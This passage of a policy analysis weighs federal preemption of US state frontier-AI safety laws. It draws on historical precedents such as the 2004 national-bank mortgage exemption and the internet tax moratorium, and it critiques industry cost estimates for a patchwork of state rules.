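| California SB 53 | Unenforceable for ten years | Main rules fall for three years | Frameworks, transparency reports and incident rules fall; whistleblower protection stays | Stricter rules stay |
| New York RAISE Act | Unenforceable for ten years | Main rules fall, including the 72-hour deadline | Main rules fall; ownership filing probably stays | 72-hour deadline stays if the federal one is longer |
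| Illinois SB 315 | Unenforceable for ten years | Main rules fall, including audits | Main rules and audits fall; whistleblower protection stays, and ownership filing probably does | Audits stay where stricter |
| California AB 2013 | Unenforceable for ten years | Falls, according to Trahan's office | Probably stays | Stays |
| Chatbot law | Unenforceable for ten years | Stays if companies can comply without retraining; otherwise disputed | Stays | Stays |
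| Ordinary tort law | Stays | Stays, except for most claims against licensed auditors | Stays, with some risk of implied preemption | Stays, with some risk of implied preemption |

Tort law is less secure under the FRONTIER Act than the table might suggest. The June draft expressly preserves common-law remedies, but the FRONTIER Act's section on state law does not mention them. That section also forbids any "other requirement" on the listed subjects, and the Supreme Court has often read "requirement" to include duties that judges enforce through lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), for example, the Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices blocked a patient's negligence claim.

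The bill's exception for general laws should protect most claims, because negligence law applies to everyone, not just AI developers. But a family might claim that a developer was negligent because it didn't hire an outside auditor or warn the public about a catastrophic risk. The developer could reply that a verdict on those grounds would create the kind of duty that Congress had reserved for the federal government. Congress could try to avoid this dispute by restoring the June draft's sentence on common-law remedies, but a court could still find implied preemption, as happened in the airbag case.

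## What happened when earlier federal laws overrode state rules

Congress hasn't passed a federal AI law whose effects could be measured, so the closest evidence comes from earlier overrides that removed state rules for some companies or places but not for others. If outcomes in the two groups followed similar trends before the override and diverged afterwards, the override is a likely cause. The best-studied case involves mortgages.

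### The 2004 exemption for national banks

In 1999 North Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law against predatory lending. By January 2007, 20 states and the District of Columbia had similar laws. They restricted loan terms that can trap borrowers, such as very high fees and penalties for repaying early. Some also required lenders to check that borrowers could afford the payments.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, adopted a rule in January 2004 that exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most state laws on mortgage terms. Independent mortgage companies still had to obey the state laws. The federal law that still applied to national banks covered only the most expensive loans, about 1 percent of the subprime market (loans to people with poor credit). Federal examiners also checked how banks lent, but mostly under guidelines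 that weren't binding. The rule was therefore close to a moratorium for national banks, because it removed most state limits on mortgage terms and left few binding federal ones.

*The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) studied about 1.07 million risky mortgages made from 2002 to 2006. It counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008.

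They first compared national banks' loans in states with and without strong lending laws, adjusting for differences such as credit scores and local house prices. Before the rule, a fixed-rate refinance loan had 35 percent lower odds of default in a state with a strong law. For loans made in 2004, the odds were only 14 percent lower. The odds of default in strong-law states had therefore risen by about 32 percent relative to other states.

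Some of that rise could have come from changes in those states' housing markets, so Ding and colleagues also looked at loans from independent mortgage companies in the same states. The odds of default on those loans rose by about 10 percent relative to the same comparison group, national bank loans elsewhere. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 gives 1.20, so they attribute a 20 percent increase in the odds to preemption. They repeated the calculation for three other types of loan.

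| Type of loan | Share of sample | Estimated effect on odds of default, loans made in 2004 | Loans made in 2005–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinance, fixed rate | 17% | 20% higher | 20% higher |
| Refinance, adjustable rate | 31% | 1% higher | No change |
| Purchase, fixed rate | 13% | 2% higher | 10% lower |
| Purchase, adjustable rate | 38% | 23% lower | 31% lower |

The report presents these results as strong support for letting states exceed a federal minimum, but the results are mixed. The largest estimates are for adjustable-rate purchase loans, and they go the other way. Ding and colleagues point out that state laws put fewer restrictions on purchase loans. That could explain why preemption had no effect on them, but not why national banks did so much better than the yardstick. More likely, independent companies' purchase loans got worse for reasons unrelated to preemption, in which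 case the yardstick may also be unreliable for refinance loans.

The estimated effect of preemption depends on which companies are compared. If independent companies in strong-law states are instead compared with independent companies in other states, the report's own estimates imply that preemption raised the odds of default on adjustable-rate refinance loans by about 22 percent in 2004, rather than 1 percent, and still had no effect in 2005 and 2006.

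*The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), the published version of the study, reports its most robust results for adjustable-rate refinance loans, where the earlier report had found almost nothing. Both versions are evidence that some refinance loans became riskier, but they differ on which ones.

The sample is also limited to loans that lenders had sold to private investors and that were still active in December 2006, so it leaves out loans that had already ended in foreclosure.

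### More credit, then a deeper bust

*Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2017) examines how the exemption affected local economies. National banks' share of mortgages ranged from 5 to 88 percent across counties, so the exemption mattered much more in some places than in others.

Their method compares two gaps. Suppose that after 2004, lending in states with strong laws grew by 30 percent in counties with many national banks and 25 percent in counties with few, a gap of 5 points. In other states it grew by 20 and 26 percent, a gap of minus 6. The estimated effect of preemption is the difference between the gaps, or 11 points. Subtracting one gap from the other removes the effects of anything that influenced national banks everywhere or all lenders in the strong-law states.

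Di Maggio and Kermani compared the tenth of counties where national banks had the largest share of lending with the tenth where they had the smallest. In states with strong laws, the exemption raised annual lending by 11 to 15 percent more in the first group. House prices and employment in shops and restaurants also grew faster there. The 2015 draft and the published paper report the same range, though the draft emphasized 15 percent and the published abstract gives 11 percent.

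The effect on late payments reversed over time. During the boom, preemption lowered the share of borrowers at least 90 days behind by about 0.4 percentage points, from an average of 1.25 percent. Easy credit and rising prices probably helped struggling borrowers refinance or sell. After the crash, the share was about 1.5 points higher in the same counties, compared with a rate of 4.8 percent in 2008. Lending there also fell further. Someone evaluating the exemption in 2006 would have found more credit, more jobs and fewer late mortgage payments, and might reasonably have called it a success.

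Three checks support the results for the boom. Counties with many national banks and counties with few had followed similar trends before 2004. There was no comparable effect in states without strong laws, where the exemption changed little. The effect on lending also appeared among neighborhoods within 10 or 15 miles of a border between a state with a strong law and one without.

Di Maggio and Kermani acknowledge that their evidence on the bust is weaker. They show that counties with larger booms had larger crashes, but many other changes by 2008 could also have hurt those counties. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2021) provide some outside support for the mechanism. In *What drove the 2003–2006 house price boom and subsequent collapse?*, they found that measures of credit supply explained local house prices in both the boom and the bust better than measures of speculation did.

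Preemption also affected lenders that it didn't exempt. *Partial Deregulation and Competition* reports that other lenders offered more loans with risky features in counties where national banks had larger market shares. The competition theory predicts this, because a lender can lose customers to a rival with fewer restrictions. Since both groups changed, comparing exempt lenders with the rest can understate the total effect.

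### The banks' defense

*The Economic Impact of Eliminating Preemption of State Consumer Protection Laws* (Mason, Kulick and Singer, 2010), which the American Bankers Association supported, defended preemption. It cites figures from the agency that had issued the exemption, which show that national banks and their subsidiaries made only about 10 percent of subprime loans in 2006 and that those loans were less likely to end in foreclosure than loans from state-regulated lenders.

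This is a good argument against blaming preemption for the whole financial crisis. But preemption could still have done harm, because national banks' loans could have been better than their competitors' and still worse than they would have been under state law. Ding and colleagues also found that national banks' loans performed better than independent companies' loans before and after 2004.

The 10 percent figure may also understate how much lending escaped state law. In states with strong laws, the share of high-cost loans from federally exempt lenders rose from 16 percent in 2004 to 46 percent in 2007, according to Ding and colleagues. These shares aren't directly comparable with the 10 percent figure, partly because they seem to include federal savings institutions, exempt since 1996. But some of the growth came from national banks buying independent mortgage companies, which could then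 stop following the state laws.

Mason and colleagues have better evidence that preemption can help consumers when states restrict prices or competition. Before federal regulators overrode state regulation of wireless phone service in 1994, customers paid more in states that regulated it, such as California and New York. Iowa's ban on fees for using another bank's cash machine reduced the number of new machines by about 12 percent in counties near the Minnesota border. Frontier safety laws don't set prices or keep out competitors, so these cases provide little evidence about the effects of preempting them.

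Another of their arguments, about compliance costs, applies more directly to AI. A study by an economist at the banking agency used share prices to infer that state lending laws burdened smaller banks operating in several states more, because they had less business to spread those costs over. Smaller AI developers could have the same problem. The three frontier laws reduce it by imposing their heaviest duties only on large companies.

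After the crisis, Congress limited the exemption. It took six years to correct the 2004 rule, even though the damage was visible across the country. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made national banks' subsidiaries follow state law again and let federal regulators override a state consumer law only if the law significantly interfered with a national bank's powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Banking Law* (2018) covers these provisions and the disputes over how to interpret them.

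### State bans on local smoking rules

Smoking laws are better evidence of what preemption does to lawmaking. Shipan and Volden found that cities were far less likely to adopt smoking rules while state preemption was in force. A 2012 study led by Paul Mowery found that states with preemption had fewer local smoking rules and that fewer of their indoor workers had smoke-free workplaces.

Smokers in those states were also less supportive of smoking restrictions. Preemption may have caused this, since people often come to accept a rule after living with it. But legislators may also have been more willing to block local rules in states where smoking restrictions were already unpopular.

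States later began to give cities their authority back. The number of states that blocked local smoking rules in government workplaces, private workplaces or restaurants fell from 19 at the end of 2004 to 12 at the end of 2009. Illinois, which had blocked most local rules for more than 15 years, let cities and counties pass their own from January 2006. Many did, and a statewide ban took effect two years later.

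Illinois's experience suggests that cities can resume lawmaking quickly after a long ban on local rules, and that local laws can build momentum for a broader law. But opinion had turned against indoor smoking by 2006, so cities may have acted faster than they would have a decade earlier. Other states' experiences are even harder to interpret because those states restored local authority in the same law that banned smoking statewide. North Carolina did this in 2009 for restaurants and bars, which left cities with less to regulate.

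If states responded to an AI moratorium in the same way, they would pass few laws while it lasted and could resume passing them soon after it ended. People would have less protection in the meantime, and later laws could not undo any resulting harm.

### California's separate standard for cars

The Clean Air Act falls between a federal floor and a federal ceiling. California set the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a historical review for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) describe how carmakers opposed the limits and then argued that California was a special case. The carmakers asked for national standards only when states such as New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own rules. In 1967 Congress preempted state emission standards for new cars but let California apply for waivers.

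The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant a waiver unless it finds that California had no reasonable basis for judging its standards at least as protective as the federal ones, that the state doesn't need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that they conflict with the act's other requirements. Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards, but only if they copy them exactly, so carmakers have to meet at most two sets of standards.

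This arrangement has helped California's rules spread and has influenced federal policy. In 2004 California adopted limits on greenhouse gases from cars, and more than a dozen states decided to follow. The EPA refused a waiver in 2008 but granted one in 2009. The following year, federal regulators issued national limits close to California's, with the carmakers' support. It is much harder to say how much the waiver has improved air quality, since cars would have become cleaner under federal standards alone.

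A waiver is vulnerable because it depends on federal permission. The first Trump administration withdrew part of a California waiver in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In June 2025, President Trump signed three resolutions canceling waivers for California's rules on zero-emission cars, zero-emission trucks and pollution from heavy-duty engines. Eleven other states had adopted the car rule, which would have phased out sales of most new gasoline cars by 2035.

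Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets simple majorities overturn recent federal regulations, to cancel the waivers. California and ten other states sued, arguing that a waiver isn't a regulation, a view Congress's own auditors shared. The resolutions left the waiver system in place, but unless a court sets them aside, the EPA can't approve those three rules again in substantially the same form.

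Congress could create a similar system for AI, with a federal standard and one stricter state alternative. For frontier models, the California effect would probably lead many developers to follow the stricter standard nationwide. California would then set the national standard for much of frontier AI, so companies that want to limit its influence would have little reason to accept the compromise. The compromise would be easier to agree on for chatbots, because companies can adapt them to each state's rules.

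### A temporary ban that became permanent

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 is the closest precedent for an AI moratorium with an end date. For three years, it barred states and cities from taxing internet access or imposing taxes that discriminated against online sales. States that already taxed internet access could continue. Supporters wanted to protect a young industry from thousands of local tax authorities while a commission studied the subject.

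| Year | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 1998 | Passed a three-year moratorium |
| 2001 | Extended it to 2003, after a lapse of a few weeks |
| 2004 | Extended it to 2007 and covered the previous year's lapse retroactively |
| 2007 | Extended it to 2014 |
| 2014–2015 | Passed several short extensions |
| 2016 | Made it permanent and gave states with older taxes until mid-2020 to end them |

By the time the moratorium became permanent, the internet industry was no longer young. Internet providers and their customers were used to the exemption, and members of Congress would have risked blame for a new tax on internet bills if they had let it end. The states that had kept their older taxes, including Texas, eventually lost them.

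This is a reason to doubt that the preemption clause in the June 2026 AI draft would have ended after three years. But one case can't show that sunset clauses generally fail. The federal ban on assault weapons expired on schedule in 2004, after ten years, because Congress didn't renew it. An AI moratorium would also be easier to oppose than the tax ban, since voters like low internet bills but tell pollsters they want AI regulated. And a divided Congress may be unable to pass an extension even if most members want one.

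### Are these cases typical?

The Carnegie review covers air travel, food labels, car emissions, genetically modified food, medicines and nuclear power. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress usually replaces the state rules it removes and rarely overrides state law across a whole policy area. The 2004 banking rule and the internet tax ban are unusual by that standard. An agency wrote the banking rule, and there was little binding federal law to replace the state rules, while the tax ban came with no federal replacement for them.

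These two cases are therefore better evidence about a moratorium, or a ceiling with weak federal rules, than about a strong federal system. A national regulator with expert staff could protect people better than the states did, and could also be stricter than companies expect. Fu and Phillips-Robins mention complaints that the federal regulators of medicines and nuclear power slow innovation more than safety requires.

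The review includes exceptions to the usual pattern. In 1978 Congress reduced federal control of airlines and barred states from regulating their "rates, routes, or services". Congress wanted airlines to compete on price, which state rules would have prevented. The review uses a selection of well-known examples, so it can't show how often Congress has preempted states without replacing their rules.

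Congress sometimes overrides state laws before a patchwork forms. In 2016 it overrode Vermont's requirement to label genetically modified food less than a month after the rule took effect, and replaced it with a much weaker national one. Vermont's was the only such law in force, but Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect once enough other states passed similar ones, and about half the states were considering labeling requirements. The food industry worried about what other states would do next, as AI companies may now.

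In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins found no serious conflict between state rules on AI development and thought broad preemption was probably unnecessary. They thought the case for federal action was strongest in model development, starting with transparency and national security. The three frontier laws enacted since then agree on most points, so there is still little conflict for Congress to resolve. However, federal agencies are better placed than states to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, which is a reason for federal rules even if state laws agree.

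### Why the effects on AI would be harder to see

Mortgage researchers had more than a million loans to study, and many went bad within a few years, so they could look for changes as small as a 20 percent rise in the odds of default. The same rise in the risk of an AI catastrophe would be almost impossible to detect, and a catastrophe could be the first clear evidence of a mistake. Researchers could learn little about the risk of such a rare event from even ten years without one.

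Researchers studying a federal law on frontier models would also lack a comparison group. The banking rule provided one because it left some lenders under state law and some states had no strong law to displace. A frontier model law would probably change the rules for every large developer in every state on the same day. Researchers could compare the years before and after, but AI is changing so quickly that they could hardly separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes.

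Incident reports are probably AI's closest equivalent to data on late mortgage payments, because smaller failures may show that a developer's safeguards are getting worse. The reports could also mislead, as mortgage data did during the boom, if models seem reliable until they are tested harder. But if a moratorium stopped states from requiring these reports and created no federal duty to file them, Congress would lose much of the evidence it would need to decide whether to renew the moratorium.

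## The arguments for and against preemption, tested

President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted a pause on state AI rules in late 2025, according to S&P Global (2025). The two leaders of the National Conference of State Legislatures, an Illinois Democrat and a Montana Republican, jointly called for "partnership, not preemption". The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about what state laws cost and what would replace them.

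### How much the frontier laws differ

Business groups argue that every new state law costs companies money, even when it resembles an existing one. Lawyers have to check each definition, and one unusual requirement can force a company to change its product. Much of this cost is the same for a company of any size, which is why Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber, argues that differing laws hurt small businesses most.

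For frontier developers, we can test this by counting duties. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares the three laws line by line, but its table needs two corrections. It shows ownership filings and administrative fees only in Illinois, but BillTrack50 lists both for New York. It also shows regular updates for whistleblowers only in Illinois, but Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* describes a similar process in California.

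With those corrections, large developers have about ten main duties, five of which are essentially the same in all three states. Developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and send each state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they must report within 24 hours any incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury.

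| Duty | Where it applies | What would satisfy all three states |
|---|---|---|
| Report other serious incidents | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Report to each state within 72 hours |
| Protect whistleblowers and give them an internal channel | California and Illinois | Cover the relevant staff everywhere |
| File a statement of ownership | New York and Illinois | File in both states |
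| Pay a share of the state's administrative costs | New York and Illinois | Pay both states |
| Hire an independent auditor | Illinois, from 2028 | One audit a year |

The count depends on how the duties are divided. But none of the duties conflict, so a developer can comply with all three laws by meeting the strictest version of each duty.

Law firms describe the same laws in opposite ways. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says that Illinois adds to an emerging patchwork, while DLA Piper (2026) calls the three laws very similar apart from the audits. Crowell & Moring goes further, saying the three states have in effect created a national standard. Both descriptions are fair, because the differences add legal work for developers but require little change to their engineering.

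The patchwork that frontier developers complain about is mostly a forecast for now, but the laws could still diverge. New York's new AI office can write regulations, and officials will review the laws' thresholds as technology changes. A fourth state could also add a duty that conflicts with the existing laws.

### What compliance costs

Nobody appears to have published a measured cost of complying with California's SB 53. The closest figures are in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), which reports several chatbots' estimates of how long a developer would need to comply with New York's original bill. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

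These estimates are guesses by AI models, based on a bill that was more demanding than the law New York eventually enacted. At $400 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost about $1.1 million, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The cost could be higher if the rules delayed a product, and Illinois's audits will add to it. But companies below $500 million in revenue are exempt from the heaviest duties, so the argument about small businesses barely applies to these three laws.

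### The $600 billion estimate

The largest figure in the AI preemption debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive notes. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that preemption would save the federal government $39 billion on contracts and raise an extra $561 billion in taxes from 2026 through 2035.

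CCIA's estimate of contract savings starts with $1.3 trillion in federal spending on professional services over ten years. CCIA puts the productivity gain for workers who use AI at 15 percent and assumes, without offering evidence, that uniform rules would increase AI use by 20 percent. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 3 percent saving, or $39 billion.

The tax estimate depends on a much bigger assumption, that AI will make the economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035. That projection comes from *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model. CCIA assumes the gain grows evenly, from $47 billion of extra output in 2026 to $659 billion in 2035, for a total of about $3.24 trillion over the ten years. The federal government usually collects 17.3 percent of output, which gives $561 billion.

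But Arnon was comparing an economy that has AI with one that doesn't. CCIA credits the whole difference to preemption, which assumes AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years unless Congress overrode state laws. Arnon's projection bases the speed of adoption on earlier technologies such as personal computers and the internet, and doesn't depend on preemption.

A fairer calculation would count only the part of AI's benefit that preemption adds. Suppose preemption made that benefit 20 percent larger, in line with CCIA's assumption about AI use. If the $561 billion is the total with preemption, the total without it would be $561 billion divided by 1.2, or about $467 billion, so preemption would be worth about $94 billion in taxes. If preemption made the benefit only 2 percent larger, it would be worth $11 billion.

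Arnon also gives a very preliminary estimate that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. Deficits and tax receipts aren't the same thing, but it is hard to see how preemption alone could bring in more tax revenue than that.

CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, had put the savings at $269 billion six months earlier. It assumed that AI would add 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, while the later version assumed about 0.15. The later total was still more than twice as large because that version let each year's growth carry over into the following years. That is the right method, but neither version estimates how much state laws slow the use of AI.

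### The $1 trillion estimate

The best-known estimate of the cost of a patchwork of state laws is about privacy. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022) estimated that if all 50 states passed privacy laws, other states' laws would cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. Its publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), is a think tank that wants Congress to preempt state privacy laws.

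Castro and colleagues listed 15 kinds of privacy restriction that states had passed since 2003. They scored each state on its own restrictions plus a fraction of every other state's, giving more weight to states with more consumer business. After adjusting for how much each industry relies on data, they compared the scores with a broad measure of business profits. Each additional restriction was associated with profits about 0.39 percent lower. California's privacy law added ten restrictions, so they estimated its cost within the state at 3.9 percent of $1.19 trillion, or $46 billion a year.

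The comparison adjusts for the year, the industry and the size of the state's economy, but not for other lasting differences between states. If profits were lower in California for some unrelated reason, the estimated cost of privacy law could include that difference.

A more serious problem is that the model doesn't account for overlap between state laws. If 20 states give people the same right to delete their data, a company can build one deletion system for all of them, but the model adds a separate cost for each state's law. Fifty identical laws would cost as much in this model as 50 equally strict laws that contradict each other. The model therefore can't measure the cost of a patchwork, which comes from differences between the laws.

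The $1 trillion also overstates what a federal law would save, because businesses would have to comply with that law too. In the model, Texas businesses pay $5.3 billion a year to comply with their own state's two restrictions and $10 billion to comply with other states' laws, for a total of $15.3 billion. At the same cost per restriction, a federal law with two restrictions would cost them $5.3 billion, and one with ten, like California's, would cost them $26.5 billion. Preemption would therefore save Texas businesses money only if the federal law had fewer than about six restrictions.

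ITIF's estimate of the cost to small businesses, $20 billion to $23 billion a year, has a similar weakness. Castro and colleagues multiplied the total cost by small businesses' share of payroll. This method assumes that small businesses bear costs in proportion to their payroll, so the estimate is not evidence that the burden falls disproportionately on them.

### Where the patchwork claim is stronger

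Laws on automated decisions affect many more businesses than frontier AI laws do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that rules on how people use AI can be as onerous as rules on AI models, and are often much more so.

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reviews one example, California's official estimate of the cost of its rules on automated decisions. The estimate assumed that 13,082 to 52,326 businesses would have to comply. Each would need 240 to 360 hours of programmers' time in the first year, at a cost of about $22,000 to $33,000. The estimated statewide cost was $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year.

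Rinehart converts these official figures into a ten-year cost of $18 billion to $28 billion, which appears to be about nine times too high. The yearly amounts add up to $2 billion to $3.1 billion over the decade, before discounting future costs. Even this lower total is far more than a handful of developers are likely to spend on paperwork for three frontier laws.

Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output under its original AI law. Colorado has since replaced that law with a less demanding one. The projection also covers the whole cost of the law, most of which would remain if Congress imposed the same duties nationally. Preemption by itself saves only the cost of complying with different state laws, so larger savings would require Congress to impose lighter duties.

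The claim has some force for chatbots, because the state laws apply to small app companies as well as large developers. But most of the laws follow the same two models, and a company can show a different notice in each state. The laws would truly conflict if one state required companies to check users' ages with identity documents and another barred them from collecting those documents.

The FRONTIER Act would therefore remove the state rules that differ least and do little about the costs that business groups complain about most.

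### One large state's power over the rest

CCIA warns that legal risk in a single state can spread across the country if companies can't avoid doing business there. The objection is democratic as well as economic, because a Texan uses AI models that follow California's rules but can't vote for California's legislators. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, but about four-fifths of Americans live outside these three states.

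The Supreme Court accepted a similar out-of-state effect in the California pork case, and Congress can override a state rule whenever it has the votes. That is a good legal answer, but Texans affected by California's rules still can't vote on them in California. The California effect is also strongest for frontier models.

A federal floor wouldn't solve this problem, since California could still exceed it and set the practice for everybody. A moratorium would leave Texans with no frontier AI rules and stop Texas from writing its own. The objection therefore supports a federal rule that also limits stricter states, the kind of law Congress has found hardest to pass.

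### National security and federal expertise

Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, makes the most careful argument for federal rules. AI may pose serious national security risks within ten years, possibly within two. If it does, it will need complicated regulation, and only the federal government has the staff, money and constitutional role to provide it. Building the necessary expertise takes years, so Bullock wants Congress to start now.

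Illinois's law, for example, requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no agency explicit power to define them for AI. AI companies will choose and pay their auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. A federal agency with power to write rules and license auditors could prevent that. In California, according to Bullock, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices only in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more.

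The best reply is that these are reasons to add federal duties, not to remove state ones. Federal and state officials already share regulation of self-driving cars. One reason to remove state duties would be that sending sensitive reports to many offices could expose them to hackers or foreign spies. Illinois reduces this risk by keeping incident reports out of public records and telling officials to consider national security before sharing them.

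An agency with the power to regulate may also not use it. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who would oversee much of the new system, had signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. Bullock still thinks the legal powers would be worth having, because events could change the administration's mind.

### Competition with China

CCIA also argues that preemption would help the United States beat China in AI. The strongest version of this argument is that AI could determine which country has the stronger military, so even a few months' delay would be dangerous.

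The argument that state laws slow developers down doesn't fit the current frontier laws well. None of them makes a developer wait for approval before releasing a model, and the likely cost of complying is tiny compared with what these companies spend. The laws may even help, because they require large developers to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, and stealing a model would save a rival far more time than a developer loses to paperwork.

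This argument would be stronger against a state law that required approval before training or release. It might also be stronger against laws on automated decisions, depending on how much they slowed the use of AI across the economy. CCIA's estimate does not include that figure.

### States act when Congress does not

Nat Purser of Public Knowledge agreed in 2025 that the country needed a unified standard, but said "where Congress has failed to act, states have stepped up". The record on AI safety and consumer privacy supports this.

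Opponents of the 2025 moratorium also argued that it would have removed state duties without replacing them with federal ones. New America's *‘Big Beautiful’ Reconciliation Bill Will Upend States’ Bottom-Up AI Governance* warned of a regulatory vacuum. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, similarly worried about losing a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI imitations. "Until we pass something that is federally preemptive, we can't call for a moratorium," she said at a hearing, according to PYMNTS. She later cosponsored a five-year compromise but then opposed it, saying it could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to the Center for American Progress (2025).

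Supporters reply that a pause would give Congress time to write a proper law. *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium* (Fung, 2025) argues that a ten-year pause is too long and proposes three years. General laws on fraud and negligence would still apply during a pause, so some protections would remain.

But a pause also weakens the pressure on Congress, because companies that no longer fear state rules have less reason to support a federal law. That pressure would return sooner with a three-year pause than with a ten-year one, unless Congress kept extending the pause, as it did with the internet tax moratorium.

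The argument about congressional inaction is much weaker against a bill that includes real federal duties. Preemption may make such a bill possible. Obernolte supported the 2025 moratorium before he agreed to the safety rules in the June 2026 draft. If states could keep all their laws, companies and many Republicans would have less reason to accept those duties.

### Uniform rules before anyone knows what works

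Bullock's main objection to the June draft is that broad preemption would block the stronger laws Bullock expects states to pass from 2027 to 2029, as the risks become harder to deny. The three existing frontier laws were meant as a foundation for these. If states can't build on them, the country might be stuck with rules designed for the models of 2026, because federal laws are so much harder to pass than state laws.

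One reply is that federal regulators can update their rules without waiting for Congress, and the June draft would have let them set minimum standards for safety frameworks and audits. This would work only if the agency chose to act and courts agreed that Congress had authorized it to. An agency could not regulate a new kind of harm that the statute left out.

The incident at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports Bullock's point about timing. SB 53 had been in force for about seven months when the attack showed that its list of reportable incidents was too narrow. The June draft had copied some of SB 53's other provisions almost word for word, before anyone could know how well they worked. Congress can correct mistakes before it passes a bill, and the FRONTIER Act defines a reportable incident more broadly. Correcting a mistake is much harder after a bill becomes law, and under a ceiling no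 state could correct it in the meantime.

### Who would enforce the rules

Researchers at New York University argued in The Washington Post's *A Dangerous Plan to ‘Win’ the AI Race is Circulating* that states had played a key role in protecting consumers because the federal government had failed to act. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a recent example of state action.

Federal agencies have been slow even with tasks the president gave them. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that by late June the Commerce Department had not published the list of onerous state laws due in March. The Federal Trade Commission's policy statement was more than two months late. Agencies may also be slow to enforce safety rules that the president cares less about.

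The states' record is mixed too, since California doesn't appear to have collected any penalties under SB 53. Federal officials can act quickly, as they did in June when they restricted an Anthropic model.

Congress could preempt differing state rules and still let state attorneys general enforce the federal law, as the June draft did. That would protect the public if a federal agency were unwilling to act, but it wouldn't help with duties that Congress had left out of the law.

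### What polls can show about preemption

Opponents of preemption often cite public support for AI regulation, but people who want AI regulated may want Congress to do it, as most Democrats in the Ohio survey of state legislators did.

Poll results on preemption could depend heavily on wording. Pollsters could describe the same bill as replacing 50 sets of rules with one national standard or as stopping states from enforcing their AI safety laws. A useful poll would specify what federal rules, if any, would replace the state ones, and whether states could go further.

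### Compromises

Some opponents of preemption reject any compromise. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who helps lead her party's House commission on AI, has denounced "any and all efforts" to preempt the states, Jung reports. Most other proposals try to limit which state laws Congress overrides or for how long, or offer something in exchange.

Bullock favors a compromise called "one-to-one preemption", in which Congress displaces state rules only on subjects where it creates strong rules of its own. Federal audits would replace state audits, for example, but state laws on children's chatbots would stay unless Congress passed its own. Anthropic also wants narrow preemption, with any ambiguity resolved in favor of the states. Bullock's compromise would address one of the main arguments for preemption, federal expertise, but companies would still face different state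 rules on subjects Congress had not covered.

Bullock thought the June draft would do more harm than good as written, and wanted Congress to strengthen its federal rules. The draft would punish a developer that failed to hire an auditor, but didn't make clear what would happen if the auditor found the developer's safeguards inadequate. It protected employees who reported violations of federal law, whom state law often protects already, but not those who warned the government about a serious but legal danger. The FRONTIER Act later adopted something close to Bullock's approach to preemption, though the meaning of its clause on "new" obligations is still unclear.

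How much state authority is worth giving up depends on how strong the federal duties are. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal duties much stronger than those in any state frontier law. The plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

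Axios reported in December that Trump's adviser David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation for its own benefit. The concern is reasonable, because a large developer can afford permanent evaluators more easily than a new rival can. Congress could reduce the problem by applying the duties only to the largest developers, as the states have done. But the plan could still make AI safer even if Amodei benefits from it.

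A sunset clause limits the damage if preemption turns out to be a mistake, provided that Congress lets preemption expire. If preemption began only when the federal duties took effect, and ended if those duties lapsed, there would be no period without rules, but the FRONTIER Act would leave a gap.

A federal floor would avoid such gaps because the state laws would stay in force. It would give companies less uniformity, but that would matter little to frontier developers while the state laws remain so similar. It would matter more for automated decisions, where thousands of businesses might have to follow several versions of a rule.

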